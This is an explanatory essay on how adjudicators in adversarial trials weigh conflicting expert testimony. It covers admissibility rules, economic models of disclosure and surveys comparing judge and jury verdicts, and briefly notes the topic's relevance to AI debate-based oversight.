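# Expertise and accuracy of judges and juries in adversarial trials

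## How courts decide between opposing experts, and what an accurate verdict is

In an adversarial trial, two opposing parties each gather their own evidence, call their own witnesses and attack the other side's, and an adjudicator (a jury, a judge or a panel) decides the dispute. Courts in England, the United States and most other countries that inherited English law work this way. When the dispute depends on medicine, engineering or economics, the adjudicator usually knows far less about the subject than the witnesses do, but still has to choose between specialists who contradict each other. Lawyers and social scientists have long argued over whether more sophisticated adjudicators, such as professional judges instead of juries or judges who hear almost only patent cases, choose better. AI safety researchers have more recently become interested in this question because some of them propose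 to supervise AI systems by having people judge debates between the systems.

### A drug-injury claim, from the hiring of experts to the verdict

Families of children with birth defects sued Merrell Dow, the maker of the morning sickness pill Bendectin. To win in a US federal court, a family had to prove that the drug can cause defects of that kind and that it caused their child's. Nobody can observe either directly, so proving them depends on experts.

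Each side finds and pays its own experts. Science reaches most of the world's courts through such experts, according to Peruzzi and Cevolani's *The gatekeeper's dilemma* (2024), and litigants have an incentive to present weak claims as solid findings. A lawyer can consult several epidemiologists and call only the one whose opinion helps the case. The chosen expert writes a report, and the other side's lawyers usually question the expert under oath before the trial.

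The judge then decides whether the jury may hear the testimony at all. For seventy years the leading test came from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 murder case in which the court refused to admit a lie-detector result: a method had to have won general acceptance among specialists in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court used a Bendectin case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, to replace it. Under the Daubert test the judge acts as a "gatekeeper" who must find scientific testimony both relevant and reliable. General acceptance still counts, but so do testing, peer review and the method's known or potential error rate. (How well judges grasp these criteria is a question with its own experiments.)

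Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. In the current text, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces reproduces, a qualified expert may testify only if the side calling that expert satisfies the judge that four conditions "more likely than not" hold:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help whoever decides the facts to follow the evidence or settle a disputed point;
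- the testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data";
- it comes from "reliable principles and methods";
- the opinion "reflects a reliable application of the principles and methods" to the case at hand.

The words "more likely than not" were added only in December 2023, as *Rule 702 Expert Testimony After the 2023 Amendments* explains. The last condition, which used to be that the expert "has reliably applied" the methods, changed at the same time and now concerns the opinion itself. Some trial judges had been admitting doubtful experts by treating reliability as a matter of "weight" for the jury, when the rule makes it a condition of admission, as JD Supra's *Clarifying the District Court’s “Gatekeeping” Responsibility* describes. Daniel Capra, reporter to the committee that drafted the amendment, recounts six years of work on it in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024).

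Judges still vary widely in how closely they examine expert testimony. Peruzzi and Cevolani distinguish whether a method is a sound source of knowledge in general (reliability) from whether the expert applied it correctly in the case at hand (applicability). In *Concord Boat v. Brunswick* (2000), boat builders accused an engine maker of anticompetitive discounts. Their economist used a textbook model of two competing firms to argue that each would have held half the sales in a fair market, but the engine maker had held about 75% before the discounts began. The appeals court threw out the testimony because the model, though respectable, did not fit this market. In 2014, by contrast, the judge in the government's case against American Express admitted testimony from the company's economist that relied on a regression (a statistical estimate of how one quantity depends on others). The government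 had objected that the economist chose poor variables, but the judge reasoned that regression is a well-established tool and that this one had no overt flaws.

Peruzzi and Cevolani think both courses are risky, because a judge who stops at the reliability question will admit good methods badly used, and one who goes on to applicability will often find that scientists have no agreed rules for it. They also observe that experts rarely fail the reliability question, since parties hire reputable people who use accepted methods. The adjudicator then has to choose between two credentialed witnesses who used recognised methods but reached opposite conclusions, which is harder than identifying a quack.

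If the judge excludes the family's only expert on causation, the family cannot prove its case, and the judge can end the suit without a trial. This happened in *Daubert*. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the appeals court excluded the families' experts in 1995 under the new test, and no jury heard them.

If the judge admits the testimony, each expert explains an opinion to the jury under questioning by the lawyer who called them. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines the expert, challenging them on fees, past statements, assumptions and neglected studies. The judge rules on objections and instructs the jury on the law. The jury decides which expert to believe, how far the science supports the conclusion in this case, whether the drug caused the injury and what the injury is worth. It normally gives no reasons. The judge can override a verdict that no reasonable jury could have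 reached, and an appeals court can correct legal errors, but neither is supposed to retry the facts. In a bench trial, which has no jury, the judge both rules on the evidence and decides the facts, and has often already seen the evidence that the rules exclude.

In Germany and France, the judge leads much of the inquiry, questions the witnesses and typically appoints the expert. The parties can criticise that expert's report or file an opinion of their own. This removes much of the contest between hired experts, but a judge without technical knowledge then relies heavily on one expert, whose mistakes may go unnoticed if no rival has the means to find them. American federal judges can also appoint neutral experts, but seldom do.

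### Who decides, and what makes an adjudicator sophisticated

Most of the research compares three kinds of adjudicator. A lay jury is a group of citizens without legal or technical training who decide one case together. A generalist judge is a professional who hears all kinds of cases, including robberies, drug-injury claims and contract disputes. A specialist judge hears mainly one kind of case, such as tax or patents. Some specialists have technical training, like the scientists and engineers who sit as judges on Germany's Federal Patent Court. Many others are lawyers who learned the subject by hearing similar cases repeatedly.

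Calling a judge "more sophisticated" than a jury conflates legal training, technical knowledge and general reasoning ability. Legal training helps with applying the burden of proof and setting aside inadmissible evidence, but not with working out whether an epidemiological study compared the right groups of mothers. Technical knowledge does help with that, but most generalist judges have no more of it than jurors do, and a jury might include a nurse or a statistician. The average judge is probably better than the average juror at general reasoning, such as noticing a contradiction or an arithmetic error, but a jury has up to twelve people who can notice it.

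The advantage people most often credit to judges is their experience of many cases. A judge who has watched a hundred experts under cross-examination has surely learned something about evasive answers, but judges hardly ever find out which of their verdicts were accurate. Unlike a weather forecaster, who learns the next day whether it rained, a judge who wrongly believed a drug company's toxicologist may never hear about the mistake.

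Judges and juries differ in all of these respects, and also in the number of people deciding. If a simple comparison found that judges were more accurate, it would not show which of their advantages was responsible.

Who should try cases is also a current political question, especially in England and Wales. The Crown Court there, which tries the more serious crimes, had a backlog of nearly 81,000 cases by autumn 2026. Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts had recommended replacing the jury with a judge and two magistrates (lay volunteers) where the likely sentence is three years or less, and having a judge alone try some complex cases such as fraud, according to a summary by JUSTICE, a law-reform charity that opposes restricting juries. The government first planned to go further and have a judge alone try cases with likely sentences under three years, predicting that trials would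 be at least 20% shorter (Westminster Brief, *Courts and Tribunals Bill*, 2026). It abandoned that plan on 4 October 2026 but kept judge-alone trials for technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases (Ministry of Justice, *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster*, 2026). The bill passed the Commons on 13 October and reached its report stage in the Lords on 1 December, so the fraud provision was not yet law (UK Parliament, *Courts and Tribunals Bill*, 2026). Accuracy has played little part in the government's public case. A minister told MPs in April that judges sitting alone save time (Hansard, 2026), and the Commons Justice Committee wanted firmer evidence even for that (Scottish Legal News, *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*). *Will removing juries speed up fraud trials?*, by the lawyer Chloe-Jane Belton (2026), says the key question is delay, not whether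 a judge understands complex financial evidence better than a jury.

### How sure the adjudicator has to be

An adjudicator also needs to know how much certainty the law requires. In most civil cases, including drug-injury claims, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. American law also has a standard between these two, "clear and convincing evidence", which a company must meet to invalidate a patent at trial.

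Civil and criminal trials require different standards of proof because some mistakes are worse than others. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, quotes Justice Harlan's opinion in *In re Winship*, the 1970 case in which the Supreme Court held that the US Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal cases. Harlan wrote that in a suit over money, wrongly favouring one side is generally no worse than wrongly favouring the other, whereas convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go.

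Suppose the probability of guilt on the evidence is *p*, and a false conviction does *k* times as much harm as a false acquittal. The expected harm is then *k*(1 − *p*) from convicting and *p* from acquitting, so convicting does less expected harm only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two errors are equally bad, this threshold is one half, which is the civil standard. If a false conviction is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

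Courts generally decline to put a number on reasonable doubt, so a judge and a jury could both put the probability of guilt at 85% and return opposite verdicts. Some of the disagreement between judges and juries may therefore come from how certain each needs to be to convict, rather than from how well either understood the experts.

### Factual and procedural accuracy

A verdict is factually accurate if it matches what really happened, and procedurally accurate if it is the verdict the law requires on the evidence presented. The statistician Spencer draws this distinction and calls the factual sense the "omniscient viewpoint". He gives the standard example of a defendant who committed the crime, but whom the prosecution's evidence is too weak to convict. An acquittal is then procedurally accurate but factually inaccurate. The French mathematician Poisson, who analysed jury error in 1837,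 used the procedural sense, so in his work the jury decides whether a defendant is "convictable".

The gap can be much wider in technical cases. Suppose good studies establish that a drug raises the rate of some birth defect by half, and that 300 children exposed to it have the defect. About 200 of them would have had it anyway and about 100 owe it to the drug, but no test can tell which are which. For each child the probability that the drug was responsible is one in three. That falls short of "more likely than not", so the maker should win all 300 cases. Every one of those verdicts would be procedurally accurate, and 100 of them would be factually wrong. An adjudicator with a doctorate in epidemiology could do no better. (Some American courts, including the one that finally disposed of *Daubert*, have for this reason asked whether a drug more than doubles the risk.)

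An admissibility ruling can also lead to a wrong verdict. If a judge wrongly excludes a sound study and the jury then finds for the drug maker, the jury may have decided correctly on the evidence it heard, and the factual mistake is the judge's.

Spencer notes that factual accuracy, as a measure of verdicts, does not depend on how well the lawyers presented the case and fits the popular idea of justice. But this measure counts the failures of investigators or scientists against the adjudicator. Procedural accuracy is fairer to the adjudicator but harder to determine because, as Spencer concedes, even a standard as fundamental as reasonable doubt is subjective in application.

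### Why verdicts are hard to check

Whichever sense of "accurate" a researcher picks, the correct verdict is usually unknown. DNA analysis after trial has exposed wrong verdicts, some in death-penalty cases. But Spencer points out that cases with a known answer are atypical and a poor guide to the rest. Most crimes leave no DNA that would settle the verdict. In the drug example, nobody will ever know which 100 children the drug harmed.

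The cases that reach trial are also an unrepresentative sample of all disputes, because clear cases usually settle. Suppose a family sues a company for $1 million and a trial would cost each side $100,000. If the family thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, it expects $600,000 from a trial after costs and should accept any offer above that. If the company also puts the family's chance at 70%, it expects to lose $800,000 by going to trial, so any settlement between the two figures leaves both sides better off. Such a settlement is impossible only when the family's estimate of its chances exceeds the company's by more than 20 percentage points. In general, that threshold is the combined trial costs divided by the amount at stake. Two sides will seldom disagree by that much when the evidence is overwhelming.

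In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes that go to trial tend to be close ones that either side might win. An adjudicator who would decide nearly every dispute correctly could therefore look mediocre on those that reach trial. Some disputes go to trial for other reasons. For example, a drug company facing thousands of similar claims may fight a case it would otherwise settle, to avoid encouraging the rest. Guilty pleas filter criminal cases much as settlements filter civil ones, and appeals filter the cases again.

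Settlement also makes it hard to compare judges and juries by their conviction rates, as does the defendant's choice between them. Defendants in many American courts can waive a jury, and they have good reason to do so when the judge seems more likely to favor them. The judges and juries in the court records have then tried different kinds of cases.

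## What economic theory predicts about the adjudicator's skill

Court records don't separate the effect of the adjudicator's skill from the effect of the kind of case, so it helps to know how much skill should matter in theory. Economists have studied this since the 1980s, mostly with models in which two parties choose what to tell someone who knows less than they do. Their best-known result is that, under strict conditions, an unsophisticated adjudicator reaches the same verdict as a highly sophisticated one. This weakens the accuracy argument for replacing juries with judges, but a technical trial can violate any of the conditions.

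### Four facts and two parties

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, a party can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it, because the adjudicator can verify whatever a party discloses.

Suppose that a family is suing a drug maker and that four facts bear on whether the drug caused a child's birth defect. The adjudicator starts at even odds. Each fact then multiplies or divides the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the fact is if one side is right than if the other is. (For simplicity, the facts are independent of one another.)

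| Fact | Helps | Effect on the odds that the drug was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A large study found more defects among exposed children | Family | × 4 |
| The mother took the drug in the weeks when the affected limb forms | Family | × 2 |
| She had an infection that can cause the same defect | Maker | ÷ 3 |
| Animal tests at high doses produced no defects | Maker | ÷ 4 |

Together the four facts give odds of 8 to 12, a probability of 40%, so the maker should win a civil case.

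A naive adjudicator takes account of what the parties show her and never wonders what they left out. If she hears only the family, she learns the first two facts, puts the odds at 8 to 1 against the maker and gets the verdict wrong. If she also hears the maker, it discloses the infection and the animal tests, and she puts the probability at 40%. The maker needs both facts to win, because the odds would be 8 to 3 against it without the animal tests and 2 to 1 against it without the infection.

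The general argument does not depend on these numbers. A party that knows all the facts can always secure the fully informed verdict by disclosing everything, so neither party will accept a verdict that is worse for it than that one. Any other verdict that is better for one party is worse for the other, so the verdict must be the fully informed one.

Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a sophisticated adjudicator may not need competition between the parties, and that competition is generally not enough for an unsophisticated one. If a sophisticated adjudicator heard only the family, she would notice that it had produced no medical records. A mother with no infection would have produced them, so the adjudicator would assume that the mother had one. She would treat the family's silence about animal tests the same way. To do this, she has to know what evidence the family could have produced and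 what it wants. An adjudicator needs less prior knowledge and less strategic sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, and in a lawsuit over money they are almost completely opposed.

### Where the argument fails

The losing side can correct the adjudicator only if it has the fact that would change the decision. Suppose the maker also holds an unpublished study that would triple the odds in the family's favor. The true odds are then 2 to 1, so the family should win. But the family cannot disclose a study it has never seen, and the naive adjudicator's estimate stays at 40%. A more suspicious adjudicator might ask why a company with a research department has produced no human studies. American courts reduce this problem by letting each side demand documents from the other before trial, but the family still has to know what to ask for.

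Much expert testimony also consists of judgments that the adjudicator cannot verify. If the family's expert persuades her that the large study deserves a factor of 8 instead of 4, the odds become 16 to 12 and the family wins. An equal exaggeration by the maker's expert would bring the odds back to 2 to 3, but the two experts may not exaggerate equally. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet model parties who can misrepresent evidence at a cost. Evidence that a party could fake may still be useful if faking it is expensive. In Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, a party's cost of producing evidence depends on how that party behaved, so the court can learn something from who was willing to produce it.

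The parties' wealth can also affect the verdict. Without the animal tests, the family in the example should win at 8 to 3. But if it cannot pay an epidemiologist to present the large study, the adjudicator hears evidence worth only 2 to 3 and the family loses. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure can deliver a given level of justice at lower social cost, but that the parties' wealth limits how much they investigate, which may produce large inequalities. Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, argues that a jury can make a mismatch between lawyers worse. In a bench trial, the judge can question a witness or suggest an argument that the weaker lawyer missed, but judges are reluctant to interfere when a jury is present.

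In technical cases, the most doubtful assumption seems to be that the adjudicator can follow the evidence. Milgrom and Roberts's naive adjudicator fails to think about the parties' motives, but she gives every disclosed fact its correct weight. A real juror may be unable to tell whether the large study deserves a factor of 4 or no weight at all, and more disclosure will not necessarily help her. The opposing expert may explain the study's flaws, but if both experts sound plausible, the juror still won't know how much weight to give it. A judge's experience does not obviously help either, because a judge who is very good at noticing a suspicious silence may still not understand a regression.

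### Naive and biased juries

In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) model a jury that starts the trial with prejudices and treats the evidence as a random sample, even though the parties have selected it. This jury still reaches the fully informed decision as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

Suppose, for example, that a buyer wants a refund for the defective share of a $25,000 shipment of crates, 60% of which are defective. The buyer shows the jury only defective crates, and the seller shows only sound ones. The jury naively treats the combined pile as a fair sample and sets the refund accordingly. Opening and testing a crate costs $100, so on average finding a defective one costs the buyer about $167 and finding a sound one costs the seller $250. Each side keeps searching until another crate would cost more than it is worth, and they stop at 36 defective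 crates and 24 sound ones. The jury correctly concludes that 60% of the shipment was defective.

Let *S* be the amount at stake, *c* the cost of a test, *p* the true defective share, and *H* and *T* the numbers of defective and sound crates in front of the jury. The buyer stops testing when *ST*/(*H* + *T*)² = *c*/*p*, and the seller when *SH*/(*H* + *T*)² = *c*/(1 − *p*). Dividing one equation by the other gives *H*/*T* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so the jury's estimate, *H*/(*H* + *T*), equals *p*.

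Competition between the parties corrects a moderate bias in the jury but not an extreme one. Suppose the jury favors the seller and starts as though it had already seen 10 sound crates. The seller presents 14 instead of 24, which saves $2,500, and the verdict does not change. But if the bias is equivalent to 40 sound crates, the seller presents none, the buyer stops after presenting about 37 defective ones, and the jury puts the defective share at 48%.

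Froeb and Kobayashi infer that criticism of juries for bias and crude reasoning "may be overstated". That seems fair under their assumptions, but these include a jury that can count and a refund that varies with the jury's estimate. An all-or-nothing verdict would give the parties different reasons to keep searching. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) were more guarded in a later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, where they compared the adversarial procedure with a neutral investigator and found that neither always does better. The parties know more but offer only their most favorable evidence, whereas the investigator draws an average sample.

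### What silence tells the adjudicator

Economists call a procedure "inquisitorial" when the judge leads the inquiry, as in Germany and France. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, showed that in his model an adversarial procedure is strictly better than an inquisitorial one even when the judge knows as much as the parties do, because the judge can assign the burden of proof and learn from a party's failure to meet it.

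Suppose a drug maker whose drug is harmless would have test results clearing it nine times in ten, while a family with a good claim could prove it only two times in ten. Neither side produces proof. The maker's silence is ten times as probable if the drug is harmful as if it is harmless, but the family's silence is only 1.25 times as probable if its claim is bad as if it is good. The adjudicator should therefore find for the family, an inference that a judge who searched alone and found nothing could not draw.

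Here the adjudicator needs a good deal of skill, because the inference depends on knowing which evidence each party was likely to have. Posner warns that jurors who do not know the rules of evidence may hold missing evidence against a party when the rules kept it out. A judge is much less likely to make that mistake.

### Do paid advocates help or hurt?

In the models so far, the parties mostly have their facts already or can buy them. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who has a reason to look for facts. Suppose a court cannot observe how hard an investigator works, so it can reward her only according to the decision that follows. Finding a study that counts against the drug earns her the reward. But if she keeps looking and finds a flaw in the study, the two findings cancel out, the court returns to its starting position and she loses the reward. She would do better to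 stop looking, or to hide the flaw. The court can avoid this by having two advocates, one rewarded if the family wins and the other if the drug's maker wins.

The economist Gordon Tullock thought that this kind of competition mostly wasted money. In his central hypothetical, which Zywicki recounts in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, each party supplies 45% of the resources in an American trial and the government supplies 10%. Only one party deserves to win, so that party's share and the government's, 55% in total, push toward the right answer, and the other 45% push against it. If a European court supplies 90% and each party 5%, the split is 95 to 5. Tullock expected the European court to be more accurate, though he admitted that his view was "more a matter of feeling" than of statistics.

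Tullock's arithmetic assumes that a dollar spent on misleading the court has as much effect as a dollar spent on informing it. In the crate example, each side spends $6,000, and the jury still gets the right answer because defective crates are easier to find. His objection to the cost is stronger. The parties spend $12,000 on a $25,000 dispute, and a neutral inspector could have tested 60 crates for $6,000.

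A rival model is much closer to Tullock's view. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) treats a lawsuit as a contest in which each side spends to win, and the judge's own inquiries can reduce that spending. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) adds a head start for the deserving party that grows with the judge's role. The parties' expected total spending equals the damages minus the head start. With no head start, it equals the full damages, and the deserving party wins only half the time. In the paper's laboratory test, a more inquisitorial procedure reduced spending, and careful defendants won more often. But the experimenters supplied the head start, so the test is better evidence about spending than about whether judges find the truth.

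Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether evidence is easier to find for a true claim than for a false one. Posner, then a federal appeals judge, thought that it generally is. He also doubted that judges would search hard, since their salary doesn't depend on what they find and outsiders can seldom tell whether they found the right facts. Lawyers who depend on winning have a much stronger incentive to search.

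Posner also thought that a judge's experience could be a handicap. Suppose a judge has seen so many guilty defendants that she starts a new trial at odds of 100 to 1 on guilt. Evidence that favors innocence by 8 to 1 lowers her odds only to 12.5 to 1. If lawyers learn that evidence has little effect on her, they will produce less of it. Her starting odds will then become less reliable, because she formed them in trials where lawyers did work hard. Even so, the reforms Posner lists include requiring educational qualifications of jurors in highly complex cases.

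Zywicki concludes that adversarial trials almost certainly cost more, and that their defenders have not shown that the trials are accurate enough to justify the extra cost. He writes that "we have no idea" whether lawyers more often uncover the truth or obscure it.

### Laboratory tests

The psychologists John Thibaut and Allan Lind and the law professor Laurens Walker ran some of the first experiments on adversarial procedure. Guerra and colleagues recount that in their 1972 experiment, the decision maker's initial bias had less effect when two opposing people presented the facts of a case than when one person did. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) then varied how far the available facts favored one side. According to Zywicki, lawyers with a weak case worked harder than neutral investigators did, but adversarial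 procedure did not produce more information in every case.

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues tested disclosure more directly in 2000. In their adversarial condition, a passive "referee" listened while two parties controlled the development and presentation of the facts. In the inquisitorial condition, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties served only as witnesses with a stake in the outcome. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and knew a fact that would discredit him. The experimenters also varied what his opponent, "Mr. Right", knew about that fact.

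Guerra and colleagues report that the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and gave more accurate decisions when Mr. Right knew nothing about what Mr. Wrong was hiding. When Mr. Right had a clue, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. This fits the theory well, because an opponent can expose a hidden fact only if he has some idea that it exists. If he has none, an adjudicator who asks her own questions has a better chance of exposing it.

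Shin's theory did worse in Block and Parker (2000), *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, which looked at trials in which the decisive fact never came out. The referees did not draw the inferences from silence that Shin's model requires, and those in the adversarial condition were more inclined to split the money equally. According to Guerra and colleagues, inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these trials. Untrained people may therefore not naturally draw the inference that makes silence so informative in Shin's model.

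### What to look for in the data

These experiments compared procedures, not adjudicators of different skill, so their implications for judges and juries still need testing. If the disclosure models are right, replacing a jury with a judge should change few verdicts when both sides are well funded, have the same documents and are arguing about facts that anyone can check. This should hold even with thousands of pages of evidence.

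Judges should do better than juries when only one side knows the decisive fact, provided they have learned to interpret that side's silence. They should also do better when one side has a much weaker lawyer, especially if the judges ask their own questions.

When two credentialed experts disagree about whether a method suits the case, however, technical training should matter rather than courtroom experience. A specialist judge with a scientific background should therefore outperform both a generalist judge and a lay jury. The generalist should have little advantage over the jury beyond any that comes from better general reasoning.

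Researchers who test these predictions have to account for how close the cases are. Evenly matched parties may bring closer cases to trial, and any two adjudicators will disagree more often about close cases. Unless a study compares cases with similarly balanced evidence, it could find the most disagreement between judges and juries when the parties are evenly matched, which is when the theory predicts that skill matters least.

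## Surveys of judges and juries deciding the same trials

Researchers can hold the closeness of the case constant by having a judge and a jury decide the same trial. The judge in a jury trial hears everything the jury hears, and while the jury deliberates, the judge writes down the verdict he or she would have given in a bench trial. Researchers then calculate the agreement rate, which is the share of trials in which the two verdicts match. In American criminal trials it was about three in four both in the 1950s and around 2000. In most of the other trials, the judge would have convicted and the jury did not.

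### Kalven and Zeisel, and a replication

The lawyer Harry Kalven and the social scientist Hans Zeisel ran the first large survey of this kind, in which 555 judges reported on 3,576 criminal trials, and published it as *The American Jury* in 1966. An earlier article by Kalven, *The Dignity of the Civil Jury* (1964), gave the results for civil trials. Judges and juries agreed on who should win 78% of the time, the same rate as in criminal trials, but their disagreements were almost evenly split, with only the jury favoring the claimant in 12% of civil trials and only the judge in 10%. Juries also awarded about 20% more money than the judges would have.

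In 2000 and 2001, the National Center for State Courts collected similar data on serious criminal trials in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, D.C., and Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) repeated the earlier analysis on 318 of these trials in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* and got nearly the same result.

| Share of criminal trials | Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | National Center, 2000–2001 |
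|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| **Agreement rate** | **78%** | **75%** |

Much of the 75% agreement could arise by chance, because judges and juries both convict most defendants. The judges in the newer data would have convicted in 81% of trials, and the juries convicted in 68%. A judge and a jury who convicted at those rates but ignored the evidence would still agree about 61% of the time. The 1950s figures give the same baseline. In Kalven's civil trials, claimants won only a little more than half the time, so chance agreement would be about 50% and the observed 78% is a stronger result.

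The table also hides the hung juries, which are juries that cannot agree on a verdict. Kalven and Zeisel counted half of them as convictions and half as acquittals. According to Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, in *The Hung Jury*, they based this on an experienced prosecutor's estimate that about half of such cases end, in practice, like an acquittal. Eisenberg and colleagues followed the same rule so that they could compare the two surveys. Other rules give different agreement rates:

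| Treatment of hung juries | Kalven and Zeisel | National Center |
|---|---|---|
| Half convictions, half acquittals | 78% | 75% |
| All count as disagreement | 75% | 70% |
| Left out | 80% | 77% |

Kalven and Zeisel's agreement rate falls to about 70% if convictions count as agreement only when the judge and jury convict on the same charge. None of these counting rules is clearly right, so a difference of a few points between two surveys may only reflect which rule the researchers used.

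Agreement between judges and juries varied widely across the four sites. Excluding hung juries, they agreed in 89% of trials in Maricopa County and 88% in Los Angeles, but in only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. In Washington, there were 25 trials in which only the judge would have convicted and 2 in which only the jury did. In Maricopa County, juries were, if anything, harsher than judges. Only the jury convicted in 6 trials and only the judge would have in 3, though a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

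Eisenberg and colleagues warn against reading too much into these differences, because the kinds of cases that go to trial vary by site. If Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, for example, prosecutors and defense lawyers will consider that when they negotiate a plea. Eisenberg and colleagues also suggest that judges and jurors of different races may disagree more. In the Bronx, 72% of judges were white, compared with 14% of jurors in the sampled trials. But the gap was also wide in Los Angeles (79% and 36%), where agreement was high, so race cannot fully explain the differences between sites.

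### Do judges need less evidence to convict?

Kalven and Zeisel thought some of the disagreements arose because juries need to be more certain than judges before they convict. The civil results fit this explanation, since judges and juries have much less room to differ in how they apply the civil standard of proof.

In the newer survey, judges, jurors and lawyers rated the strength of the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7, which allowed a better test. When the judge rated it 4, the middle of the scale, judges would have convicted in 65% of trials and juries convicted in about half. At 5, judges would have convicted in over 90% and juries in nearly 80%. The pattern was similar when the jurors' own ratings were used. Among trials that jurors rated between 3 and 5, only the judge would have convicted in 37, and only the jury convicted in 10.

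One weakness of these ratings is that the people who rated the evidence also chose a verdict. In trials where the judge rated the evidence weak (1 or 2), the jury alone convicted in five and the judge alone would have convicted in none. In trials where jurors rated it weak, the judge alone would have convicted in nine and the jury alone convicted in two. Jurors also filled in their forms after the verdict, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit it. But when Eisenberg and colleagues used the lawyers' ratings instead, judges were still more inclined than juries to convict in virtually all of their models.

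They conclude that judges have a lower threshold for conviction, but the data fit another explanation equally well. Judges may start the trial already fairly sure that the defendant is guilty, as Posner feared experienced judges would. A judge who does this but demands 90% certainty will convict on the same evidence as someone who starts out neutral and demands less certainty. The survey's verdicts and ratings cannot distinguish a low threshold from a strong initial belief in guilt.

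When researchers have asked about the threshold directly, however, judges have set it higher than jurors. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan, who asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express "beyond reasonable doubt" as a probability. The judges averaged 89% and the jurors 79%. If people acted on those numbers, juries would convict more often than judges. People may be bad at putting numbers on their own standards, and 25 jurors is a small sample, but the result makes the judges' initial beliefs a more plausible explanation for their greater willingness to convict.

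### Sympathy and rebellion

Kalven and Zeisel also asked judges why they thought the jury had disagreed with them. Farrell recounts in *Liberation reconsidered* that, based on the judges' answers, 54% of disagreements were attributed to different views of the evidence and 40% to the jury's feelings about the law or the defendant. The remaining 6% were attributed to unequal lawyers and to facts that only the judge knew. Kalven and Zeisel combined the two main causes in their "liberation hypothesis", which holds that jurors feel free to follow their sympathies when the evidence is close.

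This breakdown consists entirely of judges' guesses, which nobody checked with the jurors. Farrell also notes that Kalven and Zeisel treated the judge's verdict as a baseline that represents the law, without quite claiming that the judge was factually right.

When a jury acquits a defendant the judge would have convicted, the judge may attribute the verdict to sympathy even though the jury had reasonable doubt. *Judges and Juries* (2008) therefore used the National Center's data to examine whether the factors that influence juries but not judges are consistent with the defendant's innocence. It looked at the defendant's evidence, criminal record and reasons for refusing to plead guilty. If the defendant has no record and a credible witness, for example, the jury may have acquitted because it gave the witness more weight than the judge did, rather than because it was rebelling against the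 law.

### Do complex cases confuse juries?

If juries misunderstood difficult evidence and judges did not, the two should disagree more often as cases become more complex. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that misunderstanding was not a source of disagreement, and the US Supreme Court cited their work in *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968) as evidence that juries understand what they hear. The newer survey asked both judges and jurors to rate the complexity of the evidence, and asked judges to rate the complexity of the law. The agreement rates, with the number of trials in brackets, were as follows:

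| Type of complexity | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, as judges rated it | 76% (172) | 81% (104) | 54% (13) |
| Evidence, as jurors rated it | 84% (45) | 75% (214) | 81% (16) |
| Law, as judges rated it | 78% (149) | 77% (111) | 72% (29) |

There is no steady decline. The 54% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 13 trials, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 81%. Judges put most trials in the low-complexity group, while jurors put most in the middle group. Michael Heise's *Criminal Case Complexity* (2004) examines these perceptions, along with the lawyers'.

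Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod's *Trial Complexity* (1994), a field study of real civil and criminal trials, distinguished among complicated evidence, complicated law and the quantity of information. It too found no sign that judges and juries disagreed more in complex trials. Kalven and Zeisel's data contain one hint that juries have more difficulty with complex cases. When the evidence clearly favored one side, 2% of juries hung in easy cases and 5% in complex ones, according to Hans and colleagues.

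If judges and juries disagreed because jurors could not follow the evidence, better-educated juries should have agreed with the judge more often. In the National Center's data, juries that acquitted when the judge would have convicted were slightly better educated on average than juries that agreed with the judge to convict. Juries that convicted when the judge would have acquitted were the least educated. This pattern was only borderline significant and did not hold at every site, but it gives little support to the idea that juries acquit because they are confused.

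These results are fairly good evidence that juries cope about as well as judges with the complexity of ordinary criminal trials. They are much weaker evidence about a drug-injury suit with two epidemiologists on each side, because judges and jurors each rated fewer than 10% of the National Center's trials as highly complex. The agreement rate also cannot reveal confusion that the judge and jury share. If a mistaken expert convinces both, they will agree, and the trial will count in the jury's favor. A generalist judge with no scientific training might well share the jury's confusion, and a survey of generalist judges cannot show what a specialist would have decided.

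### Judges whose verdicts count

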